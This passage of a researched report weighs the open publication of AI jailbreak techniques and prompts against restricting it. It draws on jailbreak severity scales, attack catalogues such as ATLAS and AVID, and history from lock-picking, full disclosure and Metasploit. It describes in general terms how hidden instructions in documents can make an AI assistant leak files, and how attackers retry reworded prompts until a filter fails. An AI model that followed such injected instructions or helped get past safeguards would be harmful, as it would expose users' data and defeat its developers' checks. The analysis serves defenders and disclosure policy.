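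*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting severity separately from other measures, such as how fully the model complied and the resources the attack required, because a single number can hide what each contributes. Publishing the four CJS scores alongside the level would do much the same, since readers could see that the first jailbreak got its points for being easy and public, and the second for being powerful.

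*Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scoring system from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives 40% of the weight to the share of vendors and models affected. A jailbreak that worked on everything 0DIN tested would get 4 points whatever its output. The CJS scale gives no points directly for success against many companies' models. Such success could even reduce the capability gain score if the rater treated the other jailbroken models as existing tools.

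### Harms outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams, including social engineering that involves no malware, to other safeguards, so a jailbreak that got a chatbot to write a fraudster's phishing email would probably receive no CJS rating. A jailbreak that got a model to help with a nerve agent would not receive one either.

Relabelling the axes would not be enough to extend the scale to other harms. Breadth matters in hacking because an attacker can reuse a general technique against thousands of targets. In weapons work, an attacker might need help with only one difficult step, so a narrow jailbreak could be the most dangerous kind. CNAS's axes apply to several fields, but CNAS does not explain how to compare one field with another, so a rater could not use the axes to decide whether broad help with fraud is worse than narrow help with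 a pathogen.

### Adoption and the experience with CVSS

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, writes that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three CJS axes. A shared system would make it harder for one developer to choose a convenient baseline, but companies would still be rating their own products.

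Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to Anthropic's June outline, had already raised this concern and suggested that an independent body such as OWASP take over. OWASP is developing its own score for AI vulnerabilities in general, AIVSS, and the writer is one of its founding members. The writer thinks the worst outcome would be for every developer and regulator to invent a separate scale.

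The newsletter also warns against relying too much on any severity score. CVSS base scores do not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is important, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them. The CJS axes also do not measure whether anyone is using a jailbreak, although Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of what would trigger its fastest response.

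The axes also leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak could make a shop's customer service chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. Each organisation would have to adjust the rating for its own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects most will not, because most never did so with CVSS.

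## The case for public catalogues of attack techniques

Supporters of open catalogues want anyone to be able to look up how attackers get past a model's safeguards. They believe that capable attackers already know the methods, so keeping the methods secret mostly hides them from defenders. Daniel Miessler (2025), who tests the security of AI systems, makes this case in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. (OPSEC, or operational security, means not giving away information that an opponent could use.) Miessler was answering an essay by Disesdi Susanna Cox, which argued that testers endanger their clients by posting their prompts online.

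Miessler doesn't want to publish everything. The testers he knows may share a technique or a category of attack, but they keep back the exact prompts that worked against a client.

### What is already public

Anyone can already read a great deal about attacks on AI models, in varying detail:

| Resource | Typical entry | Could a reader repeat the attack from it? |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique in general terms, or a case study | Rarely, without further work |
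| AVID | One failure, usually of a named model or product | Sometimes |
| Research datasets | Exact prompts | Often, until a developer blocks them |
| Testers' prompt libraries | Exact prompts for reuse on many systems | Often, until a developer blocks them |

The training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in MITRE's ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter report that more than 20 case studies came from a project with member companies, and that the ATLAS website now makes it easier for anyone to propose an entry.

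AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, also covers failures that nobody caused on purpose. Its *Database* page grades reports by their evidence. For example, an "issue" rests on a handful of samples, while a "measurement" comes with data and a metric. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports when the database relaunched in 2026. More than 60 of them record jailbreaks or prompt injections, mostly under a short name that hints at the approach. AVID promises reproducible details, down to the specific model and dataset. But much of the new material came from automated scans and published lists of software flaws, and deleting AVID's copy of a listed flaw would leave the original online.

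Research datasets contain thousands of prompts, and researchers disagree about whether to release such material. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of research on AI agents built for hacking, compared 27 papers that released source code or prompts with 27 that withheld them. The papers that released material were more likely to discuss dual use (70% against 44%) and to offer defenders at least general advice (11 papers against seven). A difference of four papers is small, but it doesn't support the idea that only careless researchers publish. Some benchmark designers propose partial disclosure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that public reports could contain overall results, broad categories of attack and sanitized examples.

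### The lock controversy of 1851

In 1851, the American lock-maker Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two British locks reputed to be unpickable. One, made by Bramah, had stood for decades in the firm's shop window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, recounts that *The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people. Some journalists deliberately left Hobbs's method out of their reports.

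Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) replied that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than locksmiths could teach them, while honest owners could not protect themselves against a weakness they had never heard of. The book compares the dispute to an earlier one about newspaper reports on how London milkmen adulterated their milk. Those reports told customers about tricks the milkmen already knew.

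Hobbs had locks of his own to sell, and not everyone accepted this defence. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, Price printed a complaint that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". According to the same passage, an encyclopaedia had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier.

Events supported Hobbs only in part. Price made many enquiries and found no thief who had picked a good modern lock, so the publicity does not seem to have caused a wave of lock-picking. But if burglars had known the method all along, they had apparently found little use for it. Hobbs needed 51 hours over 16 days to open the Bramah lock, and a burglar could use a crowbar instead. Locksmiths did respond with new designs, several meant to defeat Hobbs's method. Churchill suggests that this attention to picking may have held back better protection against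 the drills that safe-breakers were starting to use.

### Full disclosure in software

Computer security researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter*, explains that researchers used to report flaws privately to the software's vendor or, from 1988, to a clearing house called CERT, which published a flaw only once a fix was ready. Vendors had little reason to hurry because nobody else would hear about a flaw until then, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

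Researchers unhappy with CERT turned to Bugtraq, a public mailing list that dates from 1993 according to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. Publishing a flaw's details to everyone, often with exploit code, became known as full disclosure. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman (2022) credit the practice with helping hackers establish themselves as employable security experts.

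Supporters of full disclosure wanted to hear about flaws even when no fix existed. According to a summary published by USENIX (1999), they thought it was better to know about an unpatched flaw than to be exposed without knowing, because someone else had probably found it too.

The best-known attack on full disclosure came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. His essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), followed a year in which five computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage. Culp pointed out that the worms used published techniques and in some cases copied published code exactly. He also thought administrators could install a patch without knowing how the flaw worked, just as people can take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), a hostile article in The Register,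 reported that large companies liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

Schneier replied that full disclosure had helped much more than it had hurt, but he accepted some limits. He would give vendors a few weeks' notice. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if the flaws were hard to fix and could cause serious harm. He also agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, since they let people with no skill break into computers.

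Public lists of flaws have been less controversial than public exploits. An entry in the CVE list does not have to explain how to exploit the flaw it records. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 330,239 entries through 2025. Of the 48,164 added that year, 2,130 concerned AI, including language model tools and the software that runs them.

### Metasploit

Metasploit went well beyond a list by providing a free toolkit of working exploits. HD Moore built it while working for a firm that broke into clients' networks to test them. He told Rhysider, who makes the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that testers in the early 2000s struggled to find exploits and could not easily tell which were safe to run on a client's computers. Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, according to *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010). Later versions let a tester combine an exploit, which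 gets into a computer, with a choice of payloads, which do something once inside. By October 2006, Metasploit had 156 exploits and 76 payloads, according to *Q&A*, an interview with Moore (Greenemeier, 2006).

Almost everyone disliked Metasploit at first. Moore's employer feared liability if a criminal used it. Hackers who traded exploits in private resented Moore for giving them away, and some attacked the project's website. Moore also told Rhysider that someone at Microsoft had repeatedly pressed his employer to fire him. But in 2006 he had told Greenemeier that no vendor had been "brazen enough" to ask him to stop producing exploits. Both statements could be true if the person at Microsoft contacted only his employer.

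The security industry later accepted the toolkit. Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009, and in the company's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalled that people had once doubted whether it was safe or even legal to use. The purchase is good evidence that professionals found Metasploit valuable, but not that it did more good than harm. Moore told Gasperson, in *Portrait*, that many system administrators thought he was more useful to attackers, while nearly all penetration testers would say the opposite.

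Metasploit also went further than some supporters of full disclosure had wanted. By 2006, Moore's team was adding a graphical interface to a tool they had first meant only for people who knew what they were doing. Five years earlier, Schneier, who supported full disclosure, had singled out "point-and-click" hacking tools as a cause of serious damage.

### The arguments for openness

Miessler's main argument is that capable attackers already know the techniques. He writes that anyone who wants to attack well-defended systems on a large scale has long known how to build software that automatically combines and varies attack prompts, and that a single request to a model can now produce such software. This is plausible for skilled attackers, but beginners may learn more from a catalogue. A good one might have saved the fraudster most of the hour he spent rewording a request for a phishing email.

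Miessler argues that publishing attack information helps defenders more than attackers. As support, he cites research by his own AI system, in which more than 64 agents debated the effects of offensive security tools. He describes the results as mixed but leaning towards defenders. A debate among AI agents can produce good arguments, but it does not measure how attackers and defenders have used published tools.

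Another argument for public catalogues is that there are many defenders. Miessler cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. Many of them are too small to have contacts at an AI company. MITRE (2026) describes the users of ATT&CK as ranging from small organisations to some of the largest American companies. If a catalogue were closed, someone would have to decide whether, say, a dental practice with a booking chatbot counts as a defender, and a criminal could apply in the name of an invented practice. Schneier warned in 2001 that a special group of insiders creates its own problems, and wrote that before full disclosure only well-connected researchers and hackers had known about flaws.

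Open catalogues also give people shared names for attacks. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. AVID lets users attach several classifications to one record, so a security team can search by ATLAS technique and a policy team by regulatory category.

The names are less settled than those for ordinary software flaws. Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, found no widely accepted equivalent of CVE for AI in 2024. They also objected that one flaw can make several ATLAS techniques possible, so an analyst may have to list it more than once. Majumdar says AVID has stopped adding entries for "vulnerabilities", as distinct from reports, until practitioners agree on what an AI vulnerability is. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026),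 in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, also call for clear standards. In any case, the need for shared names is a reason to publish names and descriptions, but not prompts, because two banks can agree on what to call an attack without either of them posting the prompt.

Supporters of full disclosure had a stronger reason to publish details: publicity makes developers fix flaws. Schneier argued that a vendor could deny a vague report and dismiss a scientific description without code as "theoretical". Moore and his colleagues published a browser flaw every day in July 2006. Moore told Greenemeier that Mozilla responded quickly to all its flaws and that Opera fixed each one in its weekly builds. Apple never replied, but eventually patched a serious one. Microsoft stopped sending progress reports, and updated Moore on more than 90 other flaws only after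 someone posted a working exploit for one of them. Moore told Rhysider that the fastest way to get a flaw fixed is to publish it the same day: "Whether it’s responsible or not, it’s effective." Rhysider objected that this leaves a lot of people exposed in the meantime.

Finally, secrecy can leave developers as the only judges of their own security. Schneier gives the example of Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution. Intel called the flaw theoretical and said the system was secure, so a potential buyer had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. Moore said on The Decibel Podcast that unless researchers share exploits widely, vendors hold all the power and customers have none. AI developers are in much the same position as Intel when they review reported jailbreaks of their own models. With the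 prompts, outsiders could have checked Anthropic's decision to reject all 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1.

### Prompts compared with exploits

Miessler thinks the objection to publishing prompts is the same one people made to Metasploit, and that critics have to explain why prompts are different. The obvious difference is that repeating the attack is a weaker test of a fix for prompts. A Metasploit exploit usually depends on a particular flaw in particular versions of a program, so it should stop working once an administrator installs a patch, and running it again is a good test of the patch. A developer who blocks a published prompt and runs it again learns only whether that wording still works. Another wording may get through, and Miessler accepts Cox's point that no defence will stop them all.

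In another respect, prompts are easier to deal with than exploits, because the developer of a hosted model can update it for every user at once. Anthropic did this when it added a classifier to Fable 5 after Amazon's report. By contrast, Culp noted that few people had installed the patches for the flaws behind the 2001 worms, even though the patches had been available for as much as a year. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats attacks on such models as an especially serious disclosure risk.

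The locks of 1851 may be a closer comparison for open-weight models. A banker who read about Hobbs could not patch the vault's lock, but could buy a different one, hire a guard or move the gold. Miessler similarly argues in his reply to Cox that defenders who understand an attack can reduce the risk even if they can't eliminate it, and that a reduction of 50 to 90% is well worth having.

He gives no source for that range, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Suppose 100 documents with hidden instructions reach a company's AI assistant in a year, and 40 of them would make it leak files. A defence that stops 80% of those leaks would still allow eight.

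Partial defences are less effective against an attacker who can keep trying. If a filter has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). A company that runs an AI assistant would therefore also need to notice failed attempts and block the attacker, or make the assistant ask permission before it sends files to anyone new. The company could do either after reading a general description of the technique, but it would need many actual prompts to find out whether its filter stops 50% of attacks or 90%.

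## The case for restricting catalogues of attack techniques

People who want to restrict catalogues mostly accept that defenders learn from them, but worry that some entries help attackers more than anyone else, and that nobody can withdraw an entry once others have copied it. Few would close whole catalogues, but they think a researcher should need a reason to publish attack details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, rejects complete openness as a default. It distinguishes releases that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

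### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this worry its usual name. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Several of Bostrom's types apply to attack catalogues:

| Type | What creates the risk | Example in an attack catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The exact text of a working jailbreak |
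| Idea hazard | A general idea without the details | A description from which a skilled attacker can work out the rest |
| Attention hazard | Pointing out something potent, even if it is already public | A list of the techniques that work most often |
| Enemy hazard | An opponent obtains useful information | A thief copies a developer's private list of unrepaired flaws |

Sometimes an attacker benefits just from knowing that something is possible. When the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within hours, readers learned that the attempt was worth making, even if they learned nothing about the method.

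Repeating information that is already public can create an attention hazard by pointing attackers to the methods that work. Attackers would otherwise have to search for these among countless ways to do harm. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. The "realized" label in ATLAS, which marks techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, could help an attacker in this way, as could a public list of the jailbreaks with the highest severity ratings.

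Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms. He did not try to measure how common or serious these harms are, and he does not conclude that people should generally keep hazardous information secret.

### Attacks that nobody can fully patch

Disesdi Susanna Cox, a security researcher and core author of OWASP's AI Exchange, argued against publishing prompts in *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* (November 2025). Miessler's reply quotes the essay at length. Cox claims that prompt attacks can't be patched. A company that hardens its chatbot against one prompt, or even 50,000, probably leaves a nearly infinite number of variants that still work. Publishing a successful prompt therefore doesn't help defenders fix the problem, and it gives attackers a starting point that they can repeatedly change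 slightly and try again.

Cox thinks this works even with a prompt the company already blocks, because a close variant may get through. She concludes that testers who keep a public library of their prompts are "endangering every client" they have ever had.

She has since cited two mathematical papers in support. *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (Cox, 2026) relies on a theorem from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. His version shows that for any set of safeguards, which can include cleaned training data, safety training and filters, some prompt will get past them.

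The theorem supports Cox's claim that no patch is complete. But it shows only that such a prompt exists, not how long someone would need to find it. The theorem would hold whether a safeguard withstood attacks for ten years or failed in ten minutes.

The other paper, Cox's own *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025), deals mainly with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering an image slightly. It cites earlier research in which the successful alterations lay in large connected regions instead of scattered pockets. Someone who has found one success should then be able to find others nearby, which is roughly what Cox expects of prompts. However, prompts may be harder to alter slightly, because changing a single word may change what a request means, while an attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount. Cox and Bunzel did not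 test prompts or measure how much work a known attack saves.

In one respect the paper supports Miessler's reply that a partial defence is still worth having. Cox and Bunzel argue that nobody can test for every attack, but that a company can choose tests that cover more of them and raise attackers' costs.

In GlobalDots' interview *AI Red Teaming Isn’t Enough*, Cox recommends that companies work out which threats matter to a particular system, test for those, and then monitor the system for departures from its normal behaviour. Suppose an AI assistant usually sends five files a day to people outside the company, and one morning it tries to send 60. The company could set the monitoring software to stop the assistant and alert a person, whatever wording the attacker had used.

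A company can set such a limit without seeing a working prompt, so Miessler's reply is a better argument for publishing descriptions of techniques than for publishing prompts. He says testers withhold the prompts that worked against clients, but that doesn't address Cox's concern, because she thinks an attacker can also start from a prompt that failed.

Miessler's claim that capable attackers already know the methods is harder to judge, because it depends on the model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, so a published prompt for either would save a capable attacker very little work. A working prompt for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted jailbreaking, could save far more. Cox's argument is therefore strongest for the best-protected models, although most public libraries probably contain little that works on them.

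To make the strongest case he can for Cox's position, Miessler compares prompts to zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before a patch exists. Security researchers broadly agree that nobody should publish a zero-day immediately, but they usually wait because they expect a patch. If a complete patch will never exist, the comparison gives researchers a reason to withhold a prompt but no date for releasing it.

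The lack of a patch can also be a reason to publish sooner, because customers gain little from a delay if no fix is coming. The August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a non-profit, covers flaws that Transluce finds when it evaluates AI systems. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially if nobody can feasibly patch the system. For most problems with a model's behaviour, such as manipulating users, it considers whether a fix is feasible before deciding whether to give the developer advance notice. It also considers whether publicity would help people choose safer products.

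### Models as readers

Critics of Metasploit worried about the people who would download it. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* adds that AI models now learn from what security researchers publish. Patrick Fussell, who wrote it and leads the IBM team that simulates attacks on clients, says any public blog post, code repository or conference recording about a new technique can become training data for a model, which can then help someone carry out the technique.

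In Fussell's account, sharing attack techniques used to be safer because attackers needed skill to use what they read. A less experienced attacker had to study the technique, set up a test system and work through failures, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell thinks a patient attacker with a reasonably good model can now assemble an attack that once took years of experience.

The same could happen with catalogues of attacks on AI models. The fraudster who spent an hour rewording a request might never have heard of ATLAS, but could ask another model for suggestions if that model had been trained on such catalogues. An agent that can browse the web could look up new entries it wasn't trained on. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that only people with the patience to read a technical paper will be able to use what's in it.

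Fussell does not measure how much of a model's help comes from published attacks and how much from its general ability to write code and solve problems. Developers can train models to refuse to help with attacks, though someone with an open-weight model can remove the refusals. Nobody can withdraw what models have already learned. If Miessler is right that one request can now produce software for generating attacks, restricting old techniques will achieve little. Fussell's argument is more persuasive for new techniques that models could not easily generate without published examples.

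Publishing attack prompts can also make them less useful for testing. Transluce may withhold some prompts even when it discloses a flaw, so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the wider problem. If every prompt were public, the developer could block those exact wordings, or the next model might learn them in training, and the model would pass the test without being much safer. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep some prompts private even if no attacker reads a catalogue.

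Fussell expects experts to discuss their most advanced work in invitation-only channels in the coming years. He sees early signs in conference talks that leave out the full code and in tools that their makers give only to known users. He does not expect public sharing to end, because the basic material that beginners learn from is already available.

Some organisations have also restricted access to ordinary software. Willison (2026) writes that Britain's National Health Service decided to close its open-source repositories after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Willison considers the decision poorly thought out. Closing a repository makes it harder for new attackers to study the code, but it shuts out volunteers who might find other flaws and does not remove copies already downloaded.

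### Why organised information can be more dangerous

A catalogue may help attackers even if every entry is already public. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) presents a dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, with columns for each prompt's source and tactic. An attacker who wanted variety could pick a few prompts for each tactic without reading 48 sets of documentation.

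Labelling the prompts that worked recently can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 old prompts, of which ten still work on a particular model. An attacker who tries them in random order will need 91 attempts on average to find one that works (1,001 ÷ 11). If the catalogue marks 50 of the prompts as recently successful, and five of those still work, an attacker who tries only the marked prompts will need 8.5 attempts on average (51 ÷ 6).

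If the developer suspends any account after 20 blocked requests, it will stop the attacker without the labels about four times in five and the attacker with the labels less than one time in ten, even though all 1,000 prompts are public in both cases.

The labels matter less to an attacker with many accounts and software to send the requests, since 91 attempts might take a few minutes. A determined group could also merge the 48 sources itself and share the result. Restricting an organised collection therefore mainly hinders beginners, and only until someone publishes another.

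Defenders would also lose out, because they can use the same labels to decide what to test first. The dataset comes with more than a million harmless prompts, which are of little use to attackers but could help a developer check that a new filter does not block ordinary requests. A maintainer worried about aggregation could publish the harmless prompts and share the sorted jailbreaks only on request.

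### The comparison with biology

Information that seems fairly safe when it is published can become more dangerous as technology improves. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were all public, while machines that make DNA were becoming more capable and easier to obtain. Similarly, a jailbreak technique that works on several generations of models might produce only a phishing email from an older model but help with an intrusion from a newer one.

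The comparison between publishing genomes and publishing prompts is imperfect. Someone who downloads a genome still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to use it, whereas a prompt may require only an account. But developers can often block a prompt within days, while a genome stays accurate indefinitely.

Research on pathogens also produces treatments and reveals weaknesses in public health, as Bostrom acknowledges, so a general ban on publishing it would also do harm. Transluce takes a narrower approach, and the first possible information hazard it lists is specific detail that would enable someone to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A tester who jailbreaks a model on such a subject could follow this approach by reporting that the safeguard failed and leaving out what the model wrote.

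### Who decides, and who loses access

Someone has to decide what to withhold from a restricted catalogue and who may see the withheld material. For *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, the author makes both decisions. The author tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and published the general approaches that succeeded, but other researchers have to request the prompts. The author also withheld descriptions of two of the harmful objectives and offers summaries of them only to verified AI safety researchers.

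The author did not notify the three developers before publication, on the grounds that the approaches were already widely known. In that case, an attacker could probably write new prompts that use them, especially if Cox is right about variants. But a researcher needs the original wording to repeat the experiment exactly, so withholding it may hinder researchers more than attackers.

Transluce likewise judges for itself whether disclosure would do more harm than good. Evaluators and researchers know the material best, but they may also have their own reasons to publish or withhold it. Bostrom observes that scholars tend to favour their own fields, and says one possible response is to have less prejudiced outsiders help decide what research to promote or restrict. He also warns that secrecy has often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access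 to secrets gives insiders status and power.

Private groups would also help some people and hurt others. The benefits Fussell lists include techniques staying effective for longer and the gap between professionals and everyone else widening again. This would help companies like IBM, which sell simulated attacks. It would also help their clients, unless real attackers found the same techniques.

Newcomers would find it harder to learn the trade. Fussell also expects that security vendors who build their detection tools from public research would have to pay for private partnerships. If a vendor were not invited to the right group, its filter would miss new attacks. A small hospital that buys its chatbot filter from that vendor could lose protection without knowing it, and would have no public catalogue to check.

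### Whether secrecy lasts

Attempts at secrecy can attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A developer who publicly demanded that a website remove a prompt might lead more people to look for copies.

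Private information also leaks, and other people may discover it independently. Any member of a group of 200 experts might forward a message or lose control of an account. Yet even temporary secrecy can be useful. In a discussion of military research, Bostrom describes how a country might accept that its discoveries will eventually leak and still stay a few steps ahead by making new ones. A developer could similarly use a few months of secrecy to build a better classifier. But it would have to use that time, and outsiders who didn't know about the flaw couldn't press it to do so.

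*AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026) sets out a method for mapping a model's weaknesses that Cox described as "also an adversarial tool". She wrote that she had privately warned the chief executives of AI security companies for more than a year that their products did not work, and that publishing was the only option left after they ignored her. In the GlobalDots interview, she said some people had told her they did not care as long as customers paid.

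Supporters of full disclosure gave much the same reason for publishing software flaws in the 1990s. Cox also wrote that hostile governments had most likely used the method already, which is close to Miessler's defence of sharing techniques. Cox could reply that, unlike a list of prompts, her method gives a company a cheaper and more systematic way to test its own models. But the method would save an attacker the same time and money.

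## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Supporters and critics of open catalogues mostly agree that one entry can help both attackers and defenders, but they disagree about who gains more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this disagreement into smaller questions, and there is at least some evidence on several of them.

### What each side gains

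Attackers gain from a publication if it gives them knowledge they would not otherwise have had and they can use it. They might have discovered a technique on their own or heard about it from other attackers. Even if the technique is new to them, they may not read the paper that describes it or may lack the skills to apply it.

The people who gain most are therefore those capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what someone publishes. The fraudster who spent an hour rewording a request could easily have used a working prompt, but might have got nothing from a research paper on the same technique. A skilled state hacking team might not have needed either.

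Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by arguing that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want their whole field to make. Miessler makes a different argument, that capable attackers already know the techniques without anyone publishing them.

Defenders gain from publication if it tells them something new, an effective fix exists, and the fix reaches the systems that need it. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop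 using master keys, which meant changing the locks in every building that relied on them. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

The framework covers only security. Publishing research has other benefits, such as letting outsiders see what AI companies are working on, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these benefits could justify a publication that helps attackers more than defenders.

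### Why software's norms may not suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI held back the full version for several months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also compared releasing the model to disclosing software flaws. Two master's students published their own version, and one of them objected that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

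A month can be enough time to patch a software flaw, but misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which take much longer to change. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit that no patch can fix. Software might detect artificial voices, but a company would have to monitor its calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers could train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

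They wrote this almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and were thinking about people using AI against society rather than attacking AI models. A jailbreak shares features with both. The developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards for everyone at once, but if Cox is right that prompt attacks can't be patched completely, the update will stop only some of them. The rest of the defence then depends on people such as bank customers, whose behaviour is much harder to change.

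### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose some attackers already know about a flaw and would use it for 100 successful attacks over the next year. The developer won't fix the flaw unless someone publishes it. Publication would let other people use it too, which would add 150 attacks if the flaw stayed unfixed. But publication would also lead to a fix that stops some of those 250 attacks.

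| | Software bug with a patch | Jailbreak that can only be partly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without publication | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks added by publication | 150 | 150 |
| Share of attacks stopped by the fix | 80% | 40% |
| Attacks prevented | 200 | 100 |
| Attacks that still succeed | 50 | 150 |
| Effect of publication | 50 fewer attacks | 50 more attacks |

The patch stops only 80% of attacks because some people install it late or never. The two cases have different results only because one fix works better than the other. Publication breaks even when the fix stops 60% of attacks (150 ÷ 250).

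The effect of publishing also depends on what attackers already know. If they would have carried out 300 attacks with the jailbreak anyway, publication would add 150, for a total of 450, and the fix would prevent 180 of those. Publishing would therefore reduce attacks even though the fix is weak. It would break even if attackers would have carried out 225 attacks anyway.

Both calculations assume that the developer acts only because of the publication. Suppose the developer would have made the same fix after a private report. Without publication, 20 attacks would succeed using the bug and 60 using the jailbreak. With publication, the totals would still be 50 and 150. Publishing would then lead to more successful attacks in both cases. A better fix could make the increase smaller, but it could not make publishing reduce the number of attacks.

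So much of the case for publishing software flaws depends on whether publicity makes vendors act when a private report would not.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT, the clearing house for software flaws. They concluded that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner.

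A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), re-examined their data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than privately reported ones. The blogger suggests this is because people tended to report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first.

After adjusting for severity and several other factors, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. However, the published output seems to show the reverse, because the 35% is an increase in the rate at which patches appeared. If the post is right to describe this as the effect of private disclosure, vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. The model also accounted for little of the variation in patch times, so the post is a weak check on the original study.

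Even if publicity made vendors faster in 2003, it may do less now, because many vendors then had little experience of handling reports from outsiders. But AI developers may be at a similar stage to the vendors of 2003, as some still have no proper channel for reporting a jailbreak.

### Whether disclosure leads to more attacks

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras looked for attacks that used software flaws before the flaws became public. Both worked at Symantec, an anti-virus company with records from 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any of the files had appeared on those computers before the flaw was disclosed.

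Researchers found 18 flaws between 2008 and 2011 that attackers had used before the flaws were disclosed, including 11 not previously known to have been used this way. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case about two and a half years. This supports the old argument for full disclosure, that someone else has probably found the flaw already. But most of these early attacks affected only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

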